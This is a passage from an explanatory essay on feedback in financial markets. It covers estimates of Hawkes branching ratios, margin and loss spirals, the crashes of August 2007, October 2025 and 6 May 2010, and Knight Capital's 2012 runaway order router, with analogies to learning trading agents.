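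Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) then let the background rate vary in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, and strongly rejected a value of 1 for the markets they considered. In *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) found that treating the background rate as constant does little harm in windows of up to two hours but can add as much as 0.3 to the estimate over several days. This is a serious problem for Hardiman and colleagues' two-month fit, even though they had adjusted for the usual daily pattern of activity.

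The way price changes are recorded can also distort the estimates. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined eight liquid US stocks, each of which trades on more than a dozen exchanges. A central processor combines the exchanges' quotes, and because these arrive at slightly different times, it often records one price move as two, less than a millisecond apart. A Hawkes fit counts the second change as a response to the first. About half of the recorded changes in such stocks come from these brief states or from quotes that a trade has just used up. When the data were not cleaned of these changes, Lee's fits put about three times as much triggering within one second. The estimate of total n still varied by a factor of up to 1.7, depending on how finely the background rate could change. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so at least the combining of quotes can't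 have distorted the estimates for that market.

More data won't necessarily settle the dispute. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) shows that when n is close to 1, each event carries very little information about the distance 1 − n. By the paper's test, the data cannot determine that distance if the number of events times (1 − n)² is around 1, as it is for a million events with an estimated n of 0.999. Yet the expected number of events per trigger rises from 100 at n = 0.99 to 1,000 at n = 0.999.

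There is good evidence for substantial short-term feedback, but only weak evidence that ordinary markets are on the edge of instability. Recent estimates for other markets do little to change this. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) puts n at 0.75 for Bitcoin. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds values close to 1 in both calm and stressed periods, differing by only 0.0025. Feedback could still rise in stress, because n doesn't include how far each order moves the price. If market makers withdrew and every sale moved the price twice as far, g would double but n might hardly change.

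### How borrowed money feeds a fall

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2008) explain in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* how g can rise during a fall. In their model, traders supply liquidity with borrowed money. Lenders finance only part of a position, and the trader has to cover the rest, which is called the margin.

Suppose a fund has $100,000 of its own and holds 10,000 shares at $100 with a margin requirement of 10 percent, which puts it exactly at its limit. The price falls by $1, and the fund loses $10,000. The margin is now $9.90 a share, so the remaining $90,000 supports only about 9,091 shares, and the fund has to sell about 909. The sale lowers the price further, which causes another loss and another sale. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral.

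The lender may also react to the fall by raising the margin. If the margin goes to 12 percent, or $11.88 a share, the $90,000 supports 7,576 shares and the fund has to sell 2,424. This starts a margin spiral, in which larger price swings lead to higher margins, more sales and still larger swings. If the price falls by $1 for every 1,818 shares sold, the gain is 0.5 when the margin stays the same and 1.33 in the round when it rises. Funds and market makers that are short of capital also buy less from other sellers, so λ rises too.

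In the model, the effect on the price of losing a dollar of capital is proportional to 1/(k − l). Here k depends on the size of the margin, and l combines the effects of rising margins and of losses on existing positions. Written as a sum, this is

1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

with one term for each trip around the loop. It is the feedback formula again, with g = l/k. Because the two spirals add up inside l, they do more damage together than separately. If a loss spiral alone has a gain of 0.3, it adds 43 percent to the first move, and a margin spiral with a gain of 0.4 adds 67 percent. Together they have a gain of 0.7 and add 233 percent.

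In the model, lenders who see only prices raise margins during a fall, which makes the fall worse. They can't tell forced sales from bad news, so they take the larger price swings as a sign of risk. A lender who knew that a forced sale had pushed the price below the asset's real value would ask for less margin, because the price should recover.

The price can drop abruptly as a result. In one numerical example, an asset is worth 120 and traders with capital of 900 are ready to buy. The price can settle at 120, or at about 94, where margins are higher and the traders can afford fewer shares. If the traders lose 150 of their capital, the price can no longer settle at 120, only at a much lower level. The simple formula, which keeps g constant, has no such jumps.

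The 1987 stock market crash shared several features with the model. Margins on futures contracts rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that October. Thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's official market-making units had no buying power left by the close on 19 October, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission report that Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote.

### August 2007

During the week of 6 August 2007, several funds that chose shares by computer suffered the worst losses in their history. They held shares that their models rated cheap and had sold short those rated expensive (sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less), so movements of the whole market would largely cancel out. This protected them from a general fall but not from other funds with similar portfolios. When one such fund closes its positions, it sells the cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones, and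 both trades move prices against everyone with the same positions.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used hedge-fund data and a simulated trading strategy to reconstruct the week. They hypothesize that at least one large portfolio of this type was sold off quickly. From the speed and the effect on prices, they thought a forced sale likely, by a multi-strategy fund or a bank's own trading desk, possibly after a margin call. The losses then put pressure on other funds. They inferred the trigger from prices and did not name the seller.

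In a second paper, published in 2011 and based partly on transactions data, Khandani and Lo give a more exact timeline. They identified a small sell-off on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. Market makers began to withdraw on 8 August. Their evidence for the withdrawal is a simulated fast market-making strategy that lost heavily that week but made money before and after it. A week passed between the first sell-off and the loss of liquidity, so the people in charge had time to decide how to respond, and their decisions were probably part of the feedback.

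### October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges leave much less to human decisions. Traders there use borrowed money to bet on prices through perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date. When a trader's margin runs low, the exchange automatically closes the position, which is called a liquidation. If the trader had bet on a rise, the liquidation is a forced sale into a falling market.

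The trigger in October 2025 was public news. President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese imports at 17:00 UTC on Friday 10 October and confirmed a rate of 100 percent at 20:50, according to *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* (2025). The data company Amberdata counted $6.93 billion of liquidations in the next 40 minutes, out of a total of $9.89 billion by 03:00 the next day. Bitcoin fell by 14.5 percent, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*.

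CoinShares puts total liquidations at $19 billion, the figure most often repeated. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* gives $19 billion to $20 billion and attributes over $10 billion of it to the exchange Hyperliquid. The Hyperliquid figure alone is more than Amberdata's total for the whole market, so CryptoSlate and Amberdata must have covered different exchanges or counted liquidations differently.

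Shared margin helped the losses spread. On many exchanges, one pool of money backs all of a trader's positions. This is efficient in calm markets, but FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that under stress it ties the whole portfolio to its weakest assets. Frozen screens also kept some traders from adding money or reducing their positions in time.

Exchanges made matters worse for some careful traders through auto-deleveraging, a last resort in which an exchange closes profitable positions because the losing side can no longer pay. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that this can remove the profitable half of a hedged portfolio, leaving the trader with an unprotected bet on rising prices in a falling market. The exchange may then liquidate that position too. Stop-loss orders can also fail, because they need buyers, and market makers may have left. CoinShares reports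 that the token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001 on Binance.

The share of the fall caused by feedback is unknown. Bitcoin's 14.5 percent fall could have been a 7.25 percent response to the tariff, doubled by a gain of 0.5, or a 1.45 percent response, increased tenfold by a gain of 0.9. The conditions for a high gain had built up over months. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* reports that the value of open contracts had grown since January by 44 percent for Bitcoin and 120 percent for Ether. Cryptonewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* reports that the value of open perpetual futures across major exchanges then dropped from $217 billion to $123 billion in a day. Part of that drop reflects lower prices. In *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, however, Jenna Wright of LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, argues that the damage was localised and that the market broadly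 passed a real-time stress test.

Neither cascade is known to have started with an exploratory order, and both triggers were much larger than such an order. The feedback would have to enlarge the three-cent fall from the 600-share sale about 480 times to produce a 14.5 percent fall in a $100 share, which takes a constant gain of 0.998. If the gain instead rose to 1.33, as in the round when the lender raised the margin, and stayed there, 18 moves would be enough.

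## The flash crash of 6 May 2010, step by step

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in about four and a half minutes and then recovered, with no news to explain the fall or the recovery. Investigators know more about this fall than about those of August 2007 and October 2025, because the exchange's records linked every futures trade to the accounts involved. Staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, released their final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their description of the crash begins with one very large sale of E-mini futures.

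### A sale tied to trading volume

Prices had been slipping all day on bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against further losses on the shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

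The company used a program that split the sale into small orders. Each minute, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time for completing the sale. The 9 percent rule is sensible in normal conditions, because a busy market usually has more buyers and can absorb more selling.

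In the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-mini contracts traded each minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in about two hours and 20 minutes. On 6 May it finished in about 20 minutes. According to the staff report, the same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using methods that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

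### From the first buyers to an empty order book

The first buyers included high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-mini futures and sold the equivalent shares. The high-frequency traders could not absorb much, because they never keep large positions. All of them together held no more than about 4,000 contracts at any time. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute, so it alone could have sold them that many in a minute and a half.

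Shortly before the low point, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought. Often the buyer was another high-frequency trader, which soon wanted to sell too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the staff report. The staff called this rapid passing of contracts a "hot potato" effect.

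All those trades counted as volume, and the selling program set its speed by volume. Suppose other business produces 10,000 contracts of volume a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times, including the original sale. If the program's sales settle at S contracts a minute, then

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + m × S)

which gives

S = 900 / (1 − 0.09m)

If each contract changes hands once, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. At five times it sells about 1,640, and at ten times it sells 9,000. Above 11 times, sales keep accelerating until the 75,000 contracts run out. This loop runs through volume rather than price, so its gain, 0.09m, is separate from the feedback gain g. The two effects can reinforce each other, since faster selling lowers the price and a falling price makes other programs trade more.

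The actual value of m is unknown. Kyle, one of the economists who studied the trading records, concludes in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

Meanwhile buyers were withdrawing. By 2:45:28 the E-mini book held fewer than 1,050 contracts of resting buy orders, worth about $55 million and less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The selling program, at its average pace, could have filled them all in 23 seconds if nobody had added more. The E-mini had lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes.

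### Five seconds without trades

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), called Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-mini. Stop Logic is meant to keep stop-loss orders from triggering one another. The exchange stops matching orders when the next batch of stop-loss orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or a little over half a percent of the price at the time. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange restarts trading with an auction like the one that opens the day.

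The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for a person to do much but long enough for a program that responds within milliseconds to send many new orders. The selling program could not trade during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall.

The timing suggests that the five-second pause ended the fall, but the reporting of trades also changed at almost the same moment. Aldrich and two co-authors found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, began arriving late at about the time the crash began, and that the delay grew as prices fell. When it reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the late trades as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on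 their screens, and returned when the labels showed which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and add that the pause may have been necessary for the reporting to recover. Because there was only one crash and one pause, nobody can be certain what would have happened without the pause.

About 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when the price reached its low at 2:45. The program sold them over the next six minutes or so while the price was rising, more than twice as fast as it had sold during the fall. Buyers had returned, and the market absorbed the faster selling without another collapse.

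### Shares at one cent

The fall had already spread to shares. Arbitrageurs who bought the cheaper futures sold SPY or the individual shares in the index, which moved the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, many of them from small investors, when few buyers were left.

The pause in futures trading did not protect individual shares. CME Group traces three, Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, that kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a share whose price was moving too fast. It took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, for Accenture at 2:46:10 and for 3M at 2:50:36. But orders then went to other exchanges, which were still open and may have had even fewer buyers, and the prices kept falling.

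Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to a 2015 article by Fox and colleagues that Aldrich and colleagues quote. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. The extreme prices came from stub quotes, orders that market makers left in the book at prices where they never expected to trade. Some market makers had to display both a buying and a selling price at all times, and a bid of one cent met the requirement. When all the serious bids had gone, an order to sell at any price traded against the stub quote.

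Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed. An investor who had sold at 59 percent below the earlier price therefore had to accept the loss, while one who had sold at 61 percent below got the shares back. A trader who had bought at one cent and quickly resold at $39 could have the purchase cancelled but still owe the shares to the buyer.

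Only part of the Dow Jones index's well-known 1,000-point fall happened within minutes, though the whole fall is often said to have been that fast. A drop of 5 to 6 percent would have been about 600 points, which fits the five-minute figure given by Dechert (2020), a law firm involved in a later case about the crash. The index had lost the rest of the 1,000 points earlier in the day.

### What the high-frequency traders did

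*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of the futures trades. It uses the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identify the buyer's and seller's accounts and show which side traded immediately against a resting order. The records don't include orders that never traded, so they don't show cancellations.

They sorted the accounts by behaviour because traders in the E-mini have no official roles. Intermediaries were accounts that traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and kept their positions very small relative to their trading. Their end-of-day position, for example, could average no more than 5 percent of their daily volume. The 16 busiest intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Both groups kept these labels however they behaved on 6 May.

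| Class | How an account qualified | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume on 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of own volume | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of own volume | 1,276 | 10.0% |
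| Small traders | Fewer than ten contracts that day | 6,880 | 0.3% |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs | 5,808 | 40.1% |

During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares to offset their purchases. The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts. According to Kyle's slides, the high-frequency traders' positions were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

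Kirilenko and colleagues compared price changes with changes in each group's holdings, second by second, to find out whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour. Outside the crash, when the price fell by one tick ($12.50 per contract), market makers on average bought about 15 more contracts than they sold in the same second, which helped to slow the fall. High-frequency traders sold about 31 more than they bought.

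During the crash, the market makers' net purchases in the same second dropped to about one contract, and in the next second they sold about 11. Most of their buying came several seconds later. The high-frequency traders kept selling into falling prices as they had all week, with no significant change in their pattern.

This can still fit the common view that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse, because a program can do more damage without changing its behaviour. The feedback gain g rises when the order book empties, even if everyone sells as before. A net sale of 31 contracts hardly matters when more than 100,000 are resting on the buying side, but it matters when only about 1,000 are.

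The evidence that high-frequency traders made the crash worse is weaker than the evidence that they were too small to have started it. Kyle's slides state that these traders dampened the fall by buying in the first minutes and then worsened it by selling. The published paper, more cautiously, notes that the sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with large further price falls. It draws no conclusion about cause from the second-by-second comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other. The staff report is not independent confirmation, since its account of the futures market relied partly on an early version of the same paper.

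### Objections to blaming one seller

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputed the staff report's emphasis on the mutual-fund company the day after the report came out. It described the sale as genuine hedging by a company with a $75 billion portfolio. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and the company sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the company accounted for less than 5 percent of all sales.

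The last figure is below the program's 9 percent target, for two likely reasons. The program used the previous minute's volume, so whenever volume doubled from one minute to the next, its sales came to only 4.5 percent of the current total. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the company's own trading data, also established that the program placed about half of its orders at set prices and waited for buyers. Orders to sell above the current price don't trade while the price is falling, but many trade once it rises. Both effects limited how much the program sold while the price was falling fastest, so the volume loop explains less of the crash than the staff's account suggests.

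The shares of volume are a less convincing defence. Much of the day's volume came from intermediaries trading contracts with each other, which didn't add to the amount that lasting buyers had to absorb. The program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, slightly more than the gap of 33,944 between fundamental sellers and fundamental buyers. Without the program's sales there might have been almost no gap, although some of the buyers might not have bought if the price had not fallen.

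The size of the sale doesn't explain how far prices fell. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2013) compared five crashes with the price falls that its model predicted from the amounts sold. In the two flash crashes among the five, prices fell further than predicted and then recovered, which suggested to Kyle and Obizhaeva that selling quickly makes the temporary effect worse. The same 75,000 contracts spread over five hours would probably have moved the price much less. The order book was also already thin when the 2010 sale began. The staff's explanation, a fast sale in a nervous market, therefore remains more plausible than the sale alone, and Chilton also concluded that "there was no one culprit".

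### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader whom the US government accused of helping to cause the crash by spoofing the E-mini market. Sarao placed large sell orders somewhat above the current price without intending to trade, which made it look as if there were more sellers than there were.

Sarao later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. According to the CFTC, he also admitted in a separate civil order that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that the original 22 charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years, but Sarao had given prosecutors "extraordinary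 cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

None of this establishes that the false orders caused the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused it. They used a record of the order book that covered ten price levels on each side and was accurate to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up far from the best price, as they would if Sarao was spoofing. But on the days they sampled, such imbalances had little or no relationship with later price changes, and the few effects they detected were tiny.

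The timing also counts against it. Sarao logged off at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the plunge, according to a New York Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?*. His false orders could still have mattered if they had already persuaded some buyers to leave. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which parts of the order book the firms' programs were reading. The false orders are therefore one more possible reason why the market was thin at 2:41, but they do little to change the account of what happened next.

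### When arbitrage stops

A third dispute concerns the arbitrageurs. Normally they connect a seller in one market to buyers in others, as Menkveld (2017) explains. If they buy 60 of every 100 E-mini contracts sold, other buyers in the futures market need to take only 40. If the arbitrageurs stop, those buyers must take all 100. In a simple model where the price moves in proportion to the number those buyers must take, each sale then moves the price two and a half times as far as before.

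Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, find suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down on 6 May. The two prices moved apart, leaving profits that arbitrageurs would normally have taken within moments. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the research adds that individual shares also began to trade at different prices on different exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares to do so were the first to collapse.

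This is compatible with the staff's account, in which arbitrageurs carried the fall from futures to shares, if arbitrage worked during the first minutes and failed later. A later failure would also help explain why prices fell fairly slowly for the first nine minutes of the sale and then plunged, which the size of the sale alone does not explain. But the crash itself could also have caused the price gaps by driving the arbitrageurs out. The order of events supports Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation but does not prove it. Of the three disputes, this one changes the account most, because it identifies a specific point at which the effect of each sale could have increased sharply.

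### A misleading signal

The selling program followed one rule throughout, and it placed orders to sell futures, not to discover how the market would respond, so it was neither learning nor exploring. It is analogous to a learner in how its actions affected the signal it relied on. The program treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but part of that volume came from other traders responding to its own sales.

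A learner could make the same mistake from experience. On ordinary days it would find that its sales moved the price less in busy minutes than in quiet ones, so its estimates would favour selling more when volume was high. That relationship did not hold on 6 May, when volume reached a record while the order book was almost empty. Exploration on ordinary days would not have revealed the danger, because the learner would never have tried a sale in conditions like those of 6 May.

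Unlike a fixed rule, a learner would eventually have responded to the terrible prices it was getting. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate would take about seven bad results to move halfway to its new value. If it revised its estimates once a minute, matching the selling program's one-minute lookback, that would have taken about seven minutes, roughly twice as long as the plunge lasted.

Exploration also becomes more disruptive as the order book empties. An exploratory order to sell 20 contracts would have been about 0.02 percent of the resting buy orders that morning but 2 percent of those left at 2:45:28. An epsilon-greedy learner that doesn't check the book is equally likely to explore at both times.

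A learning agent might also have learned the wrong lesson from the crash. If it had bought Accenture at one cent, it would have recorded a gain of more than $39 a share within a minute or so and raised its estimate of the value of buying in a collapse. The exchanges cancelled such trades hours later, but the agent would have kept the higher estimate unless its designer had provided for cancelled trades.

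## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: a faulty program in a live market

On 1 August 2012, a program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders over 45 minutes. The selling program of May 2010, by contrast, had worked as its owner intended. Knight, a New Jersey market maker that also carried out orders for other brokers, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest record of the failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

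### An old function on one server

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received customers' orders, known as parent orders, from other Knight systems, split each one into smaller child orders, and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues.

One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order. When the total reached the amount the customer had asked for, Power Peg stopped sending child orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in the router. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, which left Power Peg with no way to stop sending orders. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

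The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new trading programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for it and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with the flag set to "yes" would go to the new programme if it reached a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

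The router ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed the omission, and the firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

### Forty-five minutes of orders

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to begin emailing staff about a router error, described as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

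After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg, which processed 212 small customer orders. The router turned them into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have caught very little.

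The fault was a broken feedback loop inside the firm. A working router compares what the customer wants with what it has already traded:

shares still to trade = shares ordered − shares filled

If a customer orders 500 shares and the router trades them 100 at a time, the number left to trade falls to zero after five trades and the router stops. Without the counter, Power Peg behaved as if no shares had been filled, so there were always 500 left to trade. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Power Peg therefore had no signal to act on, whereas the selling program in 2010 had acted on one that its own sales distorted.

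Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made matters worse, because those servers still had the old code and incoming orders now started Power Peg there too. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the removal, so its share of the damage is unknown.

Senior staff could see a large position building up in an internal account, the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position was coming from.

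When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. If these positions had grown at a steady pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second.

### The loss

Knight first put its loss at $440 million, the figure in most early reports, or about $10 million a minute (Popper, 2012). In October the firm reported a final trading loss of $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012). It also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. The trading loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the same rate, a position capped at $2 million would have cost Knight about $140,000.

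Even the first estimate of the loss exceeded the $365 million in cash that Knight had reported at the end of June, according to Compliance Week's *There's always a silver lining, right?* A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for about 70 percent of the company, according to Euromoney. Within a year Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### How prices and other traders responded

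Knight's orders contained no information about the companies whose shares it was trading, so the episode gives unusually clean evidence of how a market responds to uninformed orders. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built up large holdings rose by about 4 percent during the episode, and those it sold heavily fell by about 4 percent. Both groups became much less liquid. Prices and spreads took a day to return to normal, but institutions' costs of trading these stocks stayed elevated for over a week. A learning agent estimating its price impact that week would probably have overestimated it, and such mistakes are slow to correct.

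According to the SEC, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the volume in 75 stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent in each. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the volume. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that Wizzard Software reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

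The disturbance also affected options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that option spreads for the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. Option dealers usually offset their risk by trading the underlying shares, so they charge more when they can't predict what those trades will cost.

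Whether other programs enlarged the price moves is much less certain. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), published the next day, says other computer systems detected the surge in activity and joined in. This was a journalist's inference, not based on trading data. The article also assumed that Knight's system would otherwise have traded only with itself, but the SEC later found that the router had sent real orders to outside venues.

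The SEC's order doesn't describe how other traders' programs reacted. Other traders as a group must have sold what Knight bought and bought what it sold, but some programs could still have traded in the same direction as Knight. The loss of liquidity suggests that each order moved prices further than usual. There is no comparable evidence on how many shares other programs traded in response to the price moves, so nobody can calculate the feedback gain from these findings.

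### Pauses and cancelled trades

Regulators had introduced two relevant safeguards after the 2010 crash. One required the exchange that listed a stock to pause trading if the price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes, and the pause applied on all other US stock markets. But according to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, these pauses could begin only at 9:45 a.m. or later, so they offered no protection during the first third of Knight's 45 minutes. Trading paused in only five stocks, including Molycorp, whose volume in those 45 minutes was more than twice its normal daily volume.

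The other safeguard was a clearer rule on cancelling trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks at prices 30 percent or more away from the opening price and let all other trades stand. For Wizzard, the exchange cancelled trades at $4.68 or above, according to Mondo Visione. A purchase at $4.67, a third higher than the previous night's close, stood.

Knight couldn't use its faulty software as grounds for cancelling the rest of its losing trades. The exchange's proposal for the rule, in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2010), set the 30 percent threshold for events involving 20 or more stocks. It allowed exceptions for malfunctions in the exchange's own systems, but not in those of its users. After the incident, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told Traders Magazine that the agency had no concrete plans to change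 the cancellation rules, according to a report carried by Financial Planning.

Schapiro credited both safeguards with limiting the impact. They plausibly did so for the handful of stocks they affected, but they can't be the reason most of the 154 stocks did not rise or fall further. Knight's router kept trading the other stocks until staff stopped it.

### Why the whole market did not fall

There was no flash crash in the wider market, although Euromoney described the result as one. The S&P 500 ended the day only 0.3 percent lower, and some of the affected stocks rose sharply while others plunged.

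The wider market most likely stayed calm because Knight's purchases and sales roughly balanced. In 2010 one company sold $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, and arbitrageurs passed the selling on to hundreds of shares. Knight's unwanted positions were larger in total, but its purchases exceeded its sales by only about $350 million, so an arbitrageur comparing the index with its futures would have seen little pressure in either direction. This is an inference from the size of the positions, since the SEC's order doesn't discuss the question.

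Random exploratory trades can also cancel out across a portfolio and still disturb every stock in it. If a broker's agents explore by buying 10,000 shares of one company and selling 10,000 of another at the same price, the net flow is zero, but both order books have to absorb an order. The disturbances cancel only if the agents buy and sell the same stock at about the same time.

### The SEC's case

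The SEC charged Knight under the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of that access. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under the rule. Exchanges had already brought cases of their own, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

The most important findings were that Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had come in, and no limit on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block new orders. A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

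The SEC also found that Knight had inadequate procedures for installing code and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. It judged that a simple double-check of the installation, or a procedure for acting on the 97 emails, could have prevented the incident.

Knight had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used test data in a weekend exercise and mistakenly kept using them when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

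Other breaches concerned paperwork and short sales. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete, and its reviews had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's annual certificate confirmed that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have confirmed that the controls complied. On 1 August, Knight sold shares it didn't own without arranging to borrow them and failed to mark the orders as short sales. The SEC censured the firm, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger incentive to improve their controls than the fine did.

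### How far the comparison with a learner goes

Power Peg followed fixed instructions and did not explore or adapt. Given the same orders, it would have made the same mistake the next morning. But like a learner trying a new action in a live market, it traded with real counterparties in a way nobody had tested. Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier and had changed it since. A learner's designer also hasn't seen the consequences of a new action, and without a cap on total exposure, repeated small actions can add up to a very large position.

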